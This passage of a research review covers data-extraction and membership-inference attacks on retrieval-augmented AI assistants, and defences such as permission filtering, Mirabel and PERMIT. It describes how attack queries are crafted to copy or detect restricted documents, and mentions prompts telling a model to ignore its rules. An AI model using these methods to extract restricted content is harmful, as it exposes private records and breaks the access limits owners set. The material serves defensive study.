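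Their other test is easier to interpret. They built a substitute RAG system from the answers IKEA had collected and gave it multiple-choice and open questions. The substitute performed close to the original and beat substitutes built from earlier attacks by over 40% in multiple-choice accuracy. Because a model can answer some medical questions from its training alone, Wang and colleagues also compared extraction with and without retrieval, and ran the attack on recent material the model had not seen.

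RAGCRAWLER, which Coşğun and colleagues describe, also collects information without asking for the exact text. It uses what has leaked to build a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them, and looks for areas where the graph is sparse. A language model then writes a question meant to fill in one of those areas. Each query takes at least three calls to the attacker's own model, compared with one for IKEA.

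Lyu and colleagues' attack, ALDEN, goes back to asking for the text but also estimates which topics the collection covers and in what proportion. It extracts keywords from each answer, groups them by meaning, and uses the size of each group as that topic's weight. The next query begins with the heaviest topic and adds others unlike it and unlike one another. ALDEN also scores candidate questions lower if they overlap with earlier ones.

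When queries are weighted by size, a topic that leaks a lot gets more queries and so leaks more. Lyu and colleagues counter this with a decay rule, which multiplies every weight by 1 + λᵗ after t rounds, with λ around 0.9, and then applies softmax, a function that turns numbers into probabilities. Multiplying every weight by the same factor doesn't change their proportions, so the flattening comes from softmax. For example, two topics with weights 0.6 and 0.1 start at a ratio of 6 to 1. At t = 0 the factor is 2, and the ratio after softmax is e^(1.2 − 0.2), or about 2.7 to 1. Many rounds later the factor is close to 1 and the ratio is about 1.6 to 1. The rule spreads queries across topics, but it doesn't single out the topics that have had too many.

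Lyu and colleagues tested ALDEN with 250 queries and three retrieved chunks per query on medical dialogues, emails and synthetic financial documents. These are the different chunks recovered from the medical dialogues when the attacker had no particular target:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 125 | 180 | 201 |
| RAG-Thief | 220 | 326 | 378 |
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 419 | 458 | 475 |
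| ALDEN | 594 | 649 | 688 |

With 250 searches returning three chunks each, an attack could recover at most 750 chunks, and ALDEN on GPT-4 recovered 92% of that maximum. Lyu and colleagues also report total counts, including repeats, of up to 1,714, but don't explain how these can exceed 750. The counts of distinct chunks stay within the limit, so they are safer to use.

The method recovers more when its two parts are used together than when either is used alone. On Llama 2 7B, in a version of the test aimed at personal data, the attack recovered 461 different chunks when it only estimated topics, 450 when it only spread the choice, and 574 when it did both. Giving the attack the collection's true topic distribution improved the results only slightly, so better estimates would add little.

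SNAPRAG makes new triggers by changing text that has already leaked, and the attacker doesn't need a language model. It varies how much the triggers differ from the leaked text and sends the most exploratory queries first. In the best case, Coşğun and colleagues recovered 96.9% of a collection within a fixed budget. Earlier attacks needed up to 6.77 times as many queries to extract half of a collection.

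This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that noise made for one embedding model mostly fails on another, since SNAPRAG steers with a different embedding model from the target's. The results probably differ because the noise in Gupta's study had to retrieve one particular document. An extraction attack can use any chunk it hasn't already retrieved, so a trigger that fails to retrieve the intended chunk may still return a new one.

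### Coverage, wording and facts

The results above measure three different things. Coverage is the share of the collection that has leaked. Verbatim reproduction is how closely each leaked piece matches the original wording. Arzanipour and colleagues define it formally and score it with a similarity function. Recovery of facts is how much of the content the attacker learns, regardless of wording.

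An attack can score well on one measure and badly on another. If the assistant recites the same handbook paragraph 300 times without an error, verbatim reproduction is perfect but coverage is one chunk in 1,000. ALDEN's overlap scores of 99% and above don't measure coverage, because they compare the model's output only with what the search returned. The counts of different chunks can't be converted to coverage either, because Lyu and colleagues don't give the size of the collection they indexed. If they indexed all 200,000 dialogues in the full medical dataset, 688 chunks would be roughly a third of one percent.

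A system can also leak the content of documents without their exact wording. In one test, He and colleagues had a second model summarize the retrieved documents before the main model saw them. Verbatim extraction fell to zero by their measure, but the leaked text still had a semantic similarity of 0.911 to the originals. But *RAGLeak* (2026) points out that paraphrased extraction may drop or alter important details. For example, a paraphrase of a legal handbook that changes "may" to "must" would be useless to a lawyer, even though most automatic measures would rate it as close in meaning to the original.

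The measure that matters depends on why the owner restricts the content. The handbook's publisher would probably look at wording and coverage together, because the company has paid for its employees to learn the facts. If a competitor used the answers to build a rival assistant, recovery of facts would matter more, and the substitute system built by Wang and colleagues would be the closest test. For a single patient's record, coverage is almost irrelevant, because leaking that one document may do all the harm.

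### How realistic are these attacks?

An attacker would need many queries to copy a large collection. SECRET extracted about half of 1,000 documents with 300 queries. At the same ratio, extracting half of a 100,000-chunk document store would take 30,000 queries. Lyu and colleagues measured about 26 seconds for each round of ALDEN, so a single process at that speed would have to run continuously for about nine days. The attacker would spend little money (about two cents for 250 queries, according to Lyu and colleagues), but an employee who asks an assistant 30,000 questions is easy to spot in the logs. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the attacker to a fixed number of rounds.

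A handbook may well be as small as the collections in these tests, since one thousand chunks is a plausible size for a reference work. Spread over a few months, 300 queries would look like ordinary use by a diligent employee. The percentages are therefore a fairly good guide to how much of one valuable book could be copied, but they don't extend well to a company's whole document store because the test collections are so small.

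Attackers also can't measure what percentage of a collection they have taken if they don't know its size, as Coşğun and colleagues note. An attacker with 500 chunks can't tell whether they are half of a small collection or a tenth of a larger one. Membership inference can check whether a particular document is in the collection, but only if the attacker already has a candidate to test. The handbook is again an easy case, because its table of contents would show which chapters were missing.

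IKEA assumes that the attacker knows the topic in advance. This is a reasonable assumption for an employee, and Wang and colleagues found the attack still effective without this knowledge. The pipelines tested are less realistic. Lyu and colleagues used a standard one with no built-in content filter, which they list among their limitations, and Zhang and colleagues observe that real systems have become much more complex.

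The results of different attacks are also difficult to compare. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that earlier studies share no common experimental settings. The two attacks from 2024, for example, rank differently in different studies. On GPT-4o mini without defences, He and colleagues found that the attack by Zeng and colleagues extracted more medical dialogues than the one by Qi and colleagues, 23.1% against 18.2%. On GPT-4, Lyu and colleagues found that the attack by Zeng and colleagues extracted fewer different chunks, 201 against 332.

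None of these experiments shows how readily a current model would recite its context, because the models tested (Llama 2, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) have all had successors. Newer models may refuse more often, or they may follow a well-worded instruction more faithfully. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama 2 models generally leaked somewhat more than the smaller ones. The retrieval problem depends much less on the model's age, because the retriever chooses the chunks before the model receives any input. Refusal training also offers little protection against IKEA, because an assistant that refused questions about notice periods would be useless to the company's employees.

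## Can answers reveal a restricted document without quoting it?

Extraction attacks are meant to copy text, but sometimes an attacker already has the text and wants to know only whether the collection contains it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a medical chatbot that retrieves private patient records when people ask about their health. Suppose this chatbot belongs to an addiction clinic, and an employer has a referral letter about a job applicant. If the employer can establish that the letter is in the clinic's collection, the employer learns that the applicant was very probably a patient there, even if the chatbot never quotes the letter.

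This is called membership inference. Documents in the collection are called members, and all others are non-members. The employee who worries about the restructuring can't use this method because they have no copy of the memo to test.

The clinic is exposed because its chatbot searches every patient's record for every user. With pre-filtering, the chatbot's answers to the employer would be the same whether or not the letter was in the records.

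Document owners can run the same test. Liu, Zhang and Long (2024) present their version in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* as a way to protect data producers. For example, the publisher of the legal handbook could check whether a firm without a licence had loaded it into an assistant.

### Comparing the answer with the document

Membership inference attacks that predate RAG look for signs that a model has learned its training examples too closely. A RAG system doesn't train its model on the collection, so those signs are missing. In *Generating Is Believing*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried four of these attacks on RAG systems and got AUC values between 0.485 and 0.576. AUC is the probability that a random document in the collection scores higher than a random one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

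The simplest attack designed for RAG is to ask the assistant directly whether a passage appears in its context. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen proposed it in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*. Its success depends heavily on the set-up. Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.76 to 0.85, while Liu and colleagues measured 0.49 to 0.52.

Li and colleagues introduced S2MIA, which splits the candidate document in two, sends the first part as a query, and compares the answer with the document instead of relying on the assistant's own verdict. If the document is in the collection, the search will probably return it, and the answer will share many phrases with it. The attack measures this overlap with BLEU, a score based on matching sequences of words. It also uses the answer's perplexity, which should be lower when the model has the document in its context.

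Across five language models and two sets of questions, S2MIA reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.89. It relies partly on perplexity, which it calculates from the model's word probabilities, and an ordinary user doesn't see those. In one configuration, dropping perplexity reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

All three defences that Li and colleagues tested weakened S2MIA, although their abstract claims that the attack escapes them. The AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.61 when the system paraphrased the query, and to between 0.49 and 0.60 when it was told to summarize the retrieved text instead of repeating it. Reranking had a smaller effect, leaving the AUC between 0.59 and 0.70.

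S2MIA also works less well on collections of similar documents. When Liu and colleagues tested it on conversations between patients and doctors, the search returned the target document for only 62% of the documents that were in the collection, probably because many consultations are alike. Text similarity alone gave an AUC of 0.46 on these conversations.

### Filling in missing words

Liu and colleagues' attack, MBA, is a fill-in-the-blanks test. It selects a few words in the candidate document that a small language model predicts poorly, hides them, and asks the assistant to supply them. The query still contains most of the document, so the search will usually return the original if the collection has it. The attack then counts how many blanks the assistant fills correctly.

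On the medical conversations, the assistant recovered about 90% of the hidden words for members and 20% for non-members. The AUC was between 0.86 and 0.90 on three collections. The choice of which words to hide matters, since hiding random words lowered the AUC to between 0.68 and 0.75. A model can guess an ordinary word without the document, but it is unlikely to guess the name of an unusual drug.

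A query that consists of a document full of blanks is easy to recognize as strange. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two detectors on MBA's queries. A classifier built on GPT-4o flagged 92.8%, and the commercial filter Lakera flagged 97.4%. Rewriting the queries also weakened the attack. On NFCorpus, with Llama 3.1 as the assistant's model, it reduced the AUC from 0.99 to 0.85, even though the search still returned the right document every time.

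### Asking what only the document would answer

The attack that Naseh and colleagues propose, called the interrogation attack, uses ordinary-looking questions. GPT-4o reads the candidate document and writes a short description of its topic and 30 yes/no questions about its details. Each query combines the description, which helps the search find the document, with one of the questions. GPT-4o mini answers the same questions with the document in front of it, and the attacker compares its answers with the assistant's. The score is

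S = (number correct − λ × number of "I don't know" answers) / number of questions

where λ sets the penalty for each "I don't know". Naseh and colleagues found that such an answer is stronger evidence of absence than a wrong one, because an assistant that has the document can usually attempt an answer.

They tested the attack on three public collections: NFCorpus, with about 3,500 medical documents; SCIDOCS, with about 23,000 scientific papers; and TREC-COVID, with about 116,000 papers on the coronavirus. They drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each collection. The assistants rewrote every query, retrieved three documents and used one of four language models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

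The GPT-4o classifier flagged 1.2% of the attack's queries. Lakera flagged 5.0% of them, but 12.6% of the questions in one of two sets of genuine user questions. A clinic that set Lakera to catch more of the attack would probably also block legitimate questions from patients.

The interrogation attack's AUC was between 0.93 and 0.995. AUC averages performance across thresholds, so it can be high even when some thresholds produce many false positives. Naseh and colleagues therefore also set each attack's threshold so that it wrongly identified only 1% of non-members as members. The table shows the share of members each attack found at that threshold, with ranges covering the four models. No detector screened the queries in this test, which favours S2MIA and MBA.

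| Collection | S2MIA | MBA | Interrogation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 5–21% | 14–37% | 51–90% |
| TREC-COVID | 2–18% | 24–48% | 26–52% |
| SCIDOCS | 7–28% | 40–80% | 67–91% |

The interrogation attack found more members than MBA in ten of the twelve comparisons. MBA found more in the other two, which used Llama 3.1 on TREC-COVID and SCIDOCS.

The attacker's own model calls cost $0.017 per document at January 2025 prices, so testing 1,000 letters would cost $17. It would also take 30,000 queries, which the clinic could notice. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) used open questions to reduce the number of queries per document from 30 to five. Their attack, MEntA, splits each answer into separate claims and checks which of them follow from the candidate document, so one answer can supply several pieces of evidence. The attack reached an AUC of up to 0.991.

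### How ten answers separate the two cases

One yes/no answer reveals little, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose the clinic's chatbot answers a question correctly with probability 0.9 if the referral letter is in the collection and 0.5 if it isn't. A correct answer is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with the letter present as with it absent. For a wrong answer, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the ten answers are independent, the ratios multiply, and k correct answers give a likelihood ratio of

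LR(k) = 1.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Correct answers | Probability if the letter is present | Probability if it is absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.1% | 357 |
| 9 | 38.7% | 1.0% | 39.7 |
| 8 | 19.4% | 4.4% | 4.4 |
| 7 | 5.7% | 11.7% | 0.49 |
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 82.8% | 0.054 or less |

If the employer requires at least nine correct answers, the test finds 73.6% of the letters that are present and wrongly reports 1.1% of absent letters as present. Requiring only eight raises these figures to 93.0% and 5.5%.

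The conclusion also depends on how likely the employer thought it was before the test. If that probability was 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99, nine correct answers multiply the odds by 39.7 to give 0.40, a probability of about 29%. Ten correct answers raise it to about 78%. An employer who tested every applicant and treated nine correct answers as proof would therefore wrongly accuse many people.

By the same arithmetic, asking 30 questions and requiring 22 correct answers would find 99.8% of present letters and misidentify 0.8% of absent ones. With 30 questions and a similar error rate, Naseh and colleagues found only 26% to 91% of the documents that were present. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 are invented, which may explain part of the difference, but the calculation also assumes that answers are independent, and real answers aren't.

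All the questions concern one document, so a single cause can make every answer correct. Suppose that one absent letter in ten has a near-duplicate in the collection, and that the chatbot answers questions about those letters correctly with probability 0.9. Average accuracy on absent letters barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.54. But the likelihood ratio for ten correct answers falls from 357 to

0.9¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 9.8

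The ratio can never exceed 10, however many questions the employer asks, because the near-duplicate also contains the answers to the extra questions. An attacker who treated the answers as independent would grow more certain with each one without good reason.

### Known facts and near-duplicates

Naseh and colleagues found both kinds of shared cause in the failures they examined. Without retrieving anything, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of 30 questions about one NFCorpus document, presumably from its training. For one SCIDOCS document that wasn't in the collection, the search returned the same similar paper for all 30 questions. Near-duplicates would probably have caused more errors if Naseh and colleagues hadn't removed the closest ones before testing.

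These confounds would affect the clinic differently from the tests on published papers. A model has probably never seen a private referral letter in training, so its prior knowledge should mislead the employer less often. But letters from one clinic may be very similar, and a question about a common treatment could match dozens of them. Questions about names and dates would distinguish them better. If the near-duplicate is an earlier draft of the same letter, the employer would have the wrong document but still reach the right conclusion about the patient.

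### Hiding the document from suspicious queries

Naseh and colleagues argue that any defence has to make answers about documents in the collection look like answers about documents outside it. The system could do this by answering badly when it has the document, which defeats the purpose of retrieval, or by answering well when it doesn't, in which case it hardly needs the collection.

Mirabel, the defence that Choi and colleagues developed, makes answers worse only for suspicious queries. It relies on the observation that a query written to test one document tends to be unusually similar to that document and to no other. For each query, Mirabel sets aside the highest similarity score and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. If those scores follow a bell curve, extreme value theory predicts how large the highest of n scores should be. Mirabel flags the query if its highest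 score exceeds

τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ/√(2 ln n)

where c is about 2.97 at the 5% significance level that Choi and colleagues used. With 10,000 documents, a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.30 + 0.215 + 0.035 = 0.55. If the employer's query scored 0.80 against the referral letter, Mirabel would remove the letter from the results, and the chatbot would answer from the next-best documents. It doesn't refuse, because a refusal could tell the employer that the query had hit something.

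Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on the same three public collections. It reduced the interrogation attack's average advantage over guessing from 34.6 percentage points to 3.4, MBA's from 36.5 to 8.6 and S2MIA's from 14.4 to 1.7. It also detected 71% to 84% of the interrogation attack's queries about documents in the collection, while a GPT-4o classifier detected at most 1.6%.

The defense seemed to affect ordinary users only slightly. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the collection, the share of correct answers fell from 27.2% to 25.3% and from 73.0% to 70.0%. Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single document can change the output much, reduced them to 3.0% and 25.5%.

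Wikipedia is an easy test, though. Choi and colleagues say the loss is small because ordinary questions draw on several relevant documents, so the system can still answer without one of them. This isn't true of a question about a particular patient, or of the employee's question about parental leave, which only the leave policy answers.

False alarms are also common. In the NFCorpus test against S2MIA, Mirabel caught every query about a member but, judging by the reported precision, also flagged about 31% of the other queries, which were a mixture of ordinary questions and attacks on absent documents. Nguyen and colleagues report a false-positive rate of up to 88.1% in their tests. At rates like these, a nurse looking up the applicant's referral letter would often not get it, because Mirabel's threshold does not depend on who is asking.

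## Where should permission be checked: before the search, after it, or by the model?

Unlike Mirabel, a permission check depends on who has logged in, not on the query. The system can run this check before the search, or afterward but before the results reach the model. It can also skip the check, give the model all the results, and tell it what to withhold.

The documentation of OpenFGA, a program that stores and looks up permissions, describes the first two designs. In pre-filtering, the system fetches the list of documents the user may read and passes it to the search as a filter. In post-filtering, the system searches the whole collection, checks the user's permission for each candidate, and drops the ones the user may not read.

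In the running example the retriever keeps two chunks, and the employee's question matches the leave policy best, then the board's memo, then the severance formula. The designs therefore give the model different material:

| Design | Chunks that reach the model |
|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Leave policy, severance formula |
| Post-filtering | Leave policy |
| Instruction to withhold | Leave policy, restructuring memo |

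Filtering by permission before or after the search lets the assistant answer the question about parental leave while keeping the memo out of the prompt, whatever the query says. If the model is instead instructed to withhold the memo, the text is in the prompt and is protected only if the model follows that instruction, so an attacker can try to write a query that gets the model to reveal it.

Pre-filtering is safer, though. Under pre-filtering, the results would be the same if the memo didn't exist, as with the clinic's referral letter. Under post-filtering, the memo takes a top-two place that would otherwise have gone to the severance formula, and then the system drops it. An employee who knows the permitted documents well could ask a series of questions and note which ones get thinner answers than they should. Each thin answer would suggest that a hidden document is close to that question.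 An attacker could use this to detect documents they have never seen, but how well it would work is an open question.

### What filtering after the search costs

Post-filtering also leaves honest users with fewer results. Suppose an employee may read 10% of the chunks in a collection, and permission is unrelated to relevance. On average, only one result of a top-10 search would remain after filtering. The chance that none remains is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and in those searches the model would have only its training to answer from.

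OpenFGA recommends fetching more candidates than the system needs, for example two or three times as many. The table shows how far that goes.

| Candidates fetched | 10% readable: average left | 10% readable: chance of none | 1% readable: average left | 1% readable: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 34.9% | 0.1 | 90.4% |
| 20 | 2 | 12.2% | 0.2 | 81.8% |
| 30 | 3 | 4.2% | 0.3 | 74.0% |
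| 100 | 10 | 0.003% | 1 | 36.6% |

If the user can read a tenth of the candidates, fetching 30 instead of ten makes an empty result rare but leaves an average of only three readable chunks. The system has to fetch 100 to average ten, and even fetching 150 yields ten or more in only 94% of searches.

The last two columns are closer to what happens when a query is about a restricted topic, because permission and relevance are then no longer independent. Most of the company's text about the restructuring, for example, is probably in board papers, so most of the chunks nearest to a question about it probably are too. If the employee may read only 1% of those chunks, a top-10 search comes back empty nine times in ten. A question about parental leave loses almost nothing, because nearly everything on that subject is public.

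This is harmless when the employee wants the memo, but it is a problem when the company has also published a notice about the restructuring for all staff. The notice may rank 40th, behind the memo, its drafts and the board's minutes, and the employee then never gets the one document on the subject that was meant for them.

Nouyep, Puys and Salva measured this crowding in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026). They divided 3,600 medical documents evenly among nine access policies and searched them without a filter. About 86% of the results were unauthorized, close to the 89% expected by chance. Recall, the share of the right documents that a search finds, was 0.28 for the top ten results. It rose to 0.44 when they removed the unauthorized documents before ranking. Filtering the ten results afterwards would have left recall at 0.28, because it can't add documents that weren't among the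 ten.

### Indexes that make pre-filtering affordable

Pre-filtering is harder to do quickly. Comparing the query with every vector in a large collection takes too long, so most vector databases use an index that finds nearly all of the closest vectors without checking the whole collection. A popular type, HNSW, is a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. The search starts at one vector and keeps moving to a neighbour closer to the query.

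A permission filter works poorly with graph-based vector search. If the user may read only a tenth of the vectors, the search spends most of its steps on vectors the user may not read. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that deleting those vectors from the graph can cut links the search needs. Building a separate index for each role avoids both problems, but the database must then store a shared document once for every role that may read it.

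Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *HONEYBEE*. Their system starts with one index for everybody and splits it gradually. At each step, it picks the role that would gain the most speed for the storage added and moves that role's documents into a new partition. It stops when it reaches a storage limit. The system uses a lookup table to find which partitions to search for each query.

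To predict how many results survive, they use much the same arithmetic as the table above. If a search examines c candidates, the user may read a share s of them, and the system wants k results, then for small c

recall ≈ c × s / k

With s = 0.1 and k = 10, examining ten candidates gives a recall of 0.1. In a partition where the user may read half of the documents, examining ten candidates gives a recall of 0.5. Splitting the index therefore lets the system examine fewer candidates for the same recall.

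Zhong and colleagues report that their method runs queries up to 13.5 times faster than PostgreSQL's row-level security, which searches a shared index and then filters the results, while using 1.24 times as much memory. Their method was about as fast as keeping a separate index for each role and needed 90.4% less additional memory.

The gain depends heavily on how a company assigns permissions. This is clearest in an earlier version of the study, although its best result was lower. That version used a million rows of Wikipedia text, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles, and held recall at 0.95. Storage is measured relative to a single shared index.

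| Permission structure | Average share a user may read | Storage with one index per role | Storage with one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee against row-level security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of departments and offices | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times faster at 1.4× storage |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times faster at 1.9× storage |
| Two layers, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | Over twice as fast at about 3× storage |
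| Two layers, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain |

A company whose permissions follow clear department lines should do well, but one that has granted permissions haphazardly over many years may get results closer to those in the second row. In the last row, users can read so much that filtering after the search wastes little effort.

HoneyBee still filters after the search inside each partition, because a partition may contain documents that some of its users can't read. But it does so inside the database, before any text reaches the model.

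Han and colleagues divide the collection more finely, into blocks of documents that share exactly the same set of permitted roles. The company would have three blocks: the leave policy and severance formula, which everyone may read; the salary table, which only HR may read; and the memo, which only the board may read. Their methods, VEDA and the faster-to-build EffVEDA, then copy or merge blocks. Copying the shared block into the board's block gives board members a single index to search, but the system then stores six documents instead of four. Merging the two blocks requires no extra storage, but an ordinary employee's search then has to pass through an index that contains the memo.

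When a role needs several indexes, the search starts with those that hold only permitted documents. It then makes a standard pass through each mixed index, and looks deeper only if that index could still supply a document closer to the query than the worst of the k results found so far.

In tests on three datasets with one role per query, VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee, and EffVEDA was 8.5 to 32.6 times faster. EffVEDA took two to four seconds to divide a collection of a million vectors, while VEDA took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes. Han and colleagues also found that a single shared index with post-filtering becomes more efficient when a user may read a large part of the collection, so it may well be the better choice for the board.

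Speed aside, an index without restricted documents is safer than a merged index. If a programming error disables the filter, a search of the merged index can return the memo, but the employee's own index doesn't contain it.

### Building permissions into the vectors

Nouyep and colleagues mainly study a different way to separate users, which changes the vectors themselves. A trusted server transforms every embedding using a secret specific to its access policy, and sends only the transformed embeddings to the database. The server also transforms each query using the secret for the user's policy. Documents under other policies then score so low that an ordinary similarity search leaves them out.

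The idea is easiest to follow in a version that rotates each vector and attaches an extra block of numbers, called an anchor. Let q and d be a query and a document vector of length 1, R the rotation for the user's policy and R′ the rotation for another. Each anchor has length M, and anchors of different policies are perpendicular, so their dot product is 0. Turning two vectors by the same rotation doesn't change their dot product. After the server scales everything back to length 1, the similarities are

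same policy: (q · d + M²) / (1 + M²)

different policies: (Rq · R′d) / (1 + M²)

Since both dot products lie between −1 and 1, a permitted document scores at least (M² − 1)/(1 + M²), and a forbidden one scores at most 1/(1 + M²). If M² is greater than 2, every permitted document outranks every forbidden one for any query. With M² = 3, for example, permitted documents score at least 0.5 and forbidden ones at most 0.25.

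The published schemes that Nouyep and colleagues tested worked as promised. No query returned an unauthorized document, and recall matched the ideal pre-filter's 0.44. However, the anchor's size needs to be chosen carefully, because a larger anchor brings the scores of permitted documents closer together. One scheme's code sets the anchor to a billion, for use with a different distance measure. With cosine similarity, that setting made the scores numerically indistinguishable, and recall fell to 0.02.

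The same schemes failed when the attacker had more than chat access. In these tests, the attacker colluded with the company hosting the database to obtain pairs of original embeddings and their transformed versions. With 200 to 400 pairs, the attacker could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce 80% of the original top-10 results. Forging a query that would pass under another policy took 500 to 1,800 pairs when each policy had its own secret transformation, and 200 to 300 when all policies shared one rotation. Even without pairs or keys, the host alone could group nearby vectors to tell, almost without error, which documents belonged to the same policy.

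An employee who can only type questions cannot do any of this, since the server always applies the employee's own policy. The results matter to a company that doesn't trust its database host, or whose users can submit vectors directly. Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the server should authenticate each transformed query, which brings back an ordinary check on who is asking. They did not attack ordinary permission filters, which aren't meant to hide anything from the host, so their findings are not an argument against using such filters.

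### Letting the model decide

All the methods described so far accept or reject a whole chunk. But a patient's record may give a diagnosis and a home address in the same paragraph, and a user may have clearance for only one of them. Some rules are also never written into an access list, such as a friend's request to keep something quiet. A language model could in principle handle both cases, so it matters how well models do this.

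*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first case on MedicalSys, a set of about 16,000 documents for four hospital roles, and added four permission levels per role, each of which gives access to certain fields of a record. The model received the relevant text with the question. Without rules, two small models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of cases. With the rules in the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B still did so in 9.0% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 42.2%.

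PERMIT itself changes the model's internal state instead of relying on the instruction alone. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Sun and colleagues compared hidden states with and without a permission rule in the prompt and found that the differences were concentrated in a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions and adjusts the hidden state h only along them:

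h_new = h + α Rᵀ(z_new − z), where z = Rh

Here R picks out the few directions, z is the state's position along them, and z_new is the position that suits the user's permission level, computed by a rule learned in training. An adjustment strength α of around 0.5 worked best. Too weak an adjustment lets forbidden information leak, and too strong an adjustment also suppresses permitted information.

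The table compares PERMIT with rules in the prompt and with ControlNet, an earlier method of the same type. It includes two versions of PERMIT, which compute z_new differently. F1 measures how completely and accurately the answers gave the permitted information, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Llama: leaks | Llama: F1 | Qwen: leaks | Qwen: F1 | Llama: leaks under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
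| No rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 | not reported |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 | 14.0% |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 | 7.8% |
| PERMIT, offset version | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 | 1.0% |
| PERMIT, gated version | 0.1% | 0.819 | 11.0% | 0.711 | 2.2% |

The "over 18%" improvement in F1 reported in the abstract is relative to ControlNet. Compared with rules in the prompt, PERMIT did not improve F1 on Llama, but it eliminated the measured leaks. On Qwen, it did much better than prompt rules on both F1 and leaks.

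The last column shows the results for attack prompts, which told the model to ignore its rules or claimed that the user was an administrator. The offset version leaked in 1.0% of those cases. That is a good result for a model, but an attacker can try again. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one leak. The attack prompts were also generic, not tuned against PERMIT. Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and is best used to strengthen existing access control, which seems right. Where records have clear fields, the system could also filter the fields before the model receives them.

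*ARBITER* uses a language model to check permission. Before the search, the model reads a description of each role, works out which roles could plausibly have sent the question, and blocks the question if the user's role isn't among them. After the search, a second program checks the answer against the retrieved text, and the model then judges whether the answer suits the user's role.

The test collection held 603 descriptions of spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and the user roles were character classes such as wizard and cleric. Of the 389 test questions, the system was supposed to block 261 and allow 128. The best model reached the 85% accuracy mentioned earlier, and three others reached 75% to 82%. A conventional filter that matched the user's role against each document's tags reached 91%. A system that blocked every question would score 67%, so the weakest model added little.

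The six-point gap in accuracy understates the difference in leakage. The reported precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.91 fit an accuracy of 85% only if "block" counts as the positive result. If so, the model-based filter let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions and wrongly blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones. By the same calculation, the conventional filter let through about 5 and wrongly blocked about 32. Both blocked roughly a quarter of the permitted questions, but the model-based filter let through more than four times as many forbidden ones.

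Even the conventional filter's few leaks may be due to the test material. The game's rules are public, and *ARBITER* reports that the answering model sometimes described a forbidden spell from its training, without being given the document, which it couldn't do with an unpublished board memo.

Rewording a query can also change the first filter's decision, because that filter judges the question. The model is instructed to assign a broad question to every role that might ask it. Anyone in the company might ask about its plans for next year, and the memo could still be the closest match, in which case the filter on the answer would be the last barrier.

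*MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tests the second case, unwritten rules. It simulates 50 people over 15 days, each with a personal assistant that remembers the conversations its owner took part in. The assistant should refuse some of the test questions. For example, Bob might ask Charlie's assistant what Alice said about her medical appointment, and the assistant has to infer from earlier conversations that it shouldn't tell him.

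The test covered five language models and five methods of supplying their memories. The models leaked heavily with the Oracle method, which gave them exactly the conversations that contained the answer. The other four methods failed to retrieve the protected fact at all. An assistant can't leak a fact it hasn't retrieved, so a low leakage rate is poor evidence of discretion unless the test counts refusals separately from failed searches.

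Facts that stay secret only because the search misses them are also likely to become exposed as search improves. On questions about content, switching to a better memory system raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 21 percentage points, while moving to a 32-billion-parameter model added at most 4.4 points. Developers therefore have good reason to improve the search, which will bring more protected facts to models that haven't learned to withhold them.

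### What a correct filter still lets through

A filter can apply its permission list correctly and still give the employee the memo, because the list may be out of date. When the documents live in another system, such as SharePoint, OpenFGA tells developers to synchronize both the content and the permissions. If a director leaves the board on Monday morning and the copied permissions refresh at midnight, the filter treats the former director as a board member until then. To catch this, the system can pre-filter with the copied permissions and then post-filter by checking the ten surviving chunks against the source, which takes ten lookups instead of thousands.

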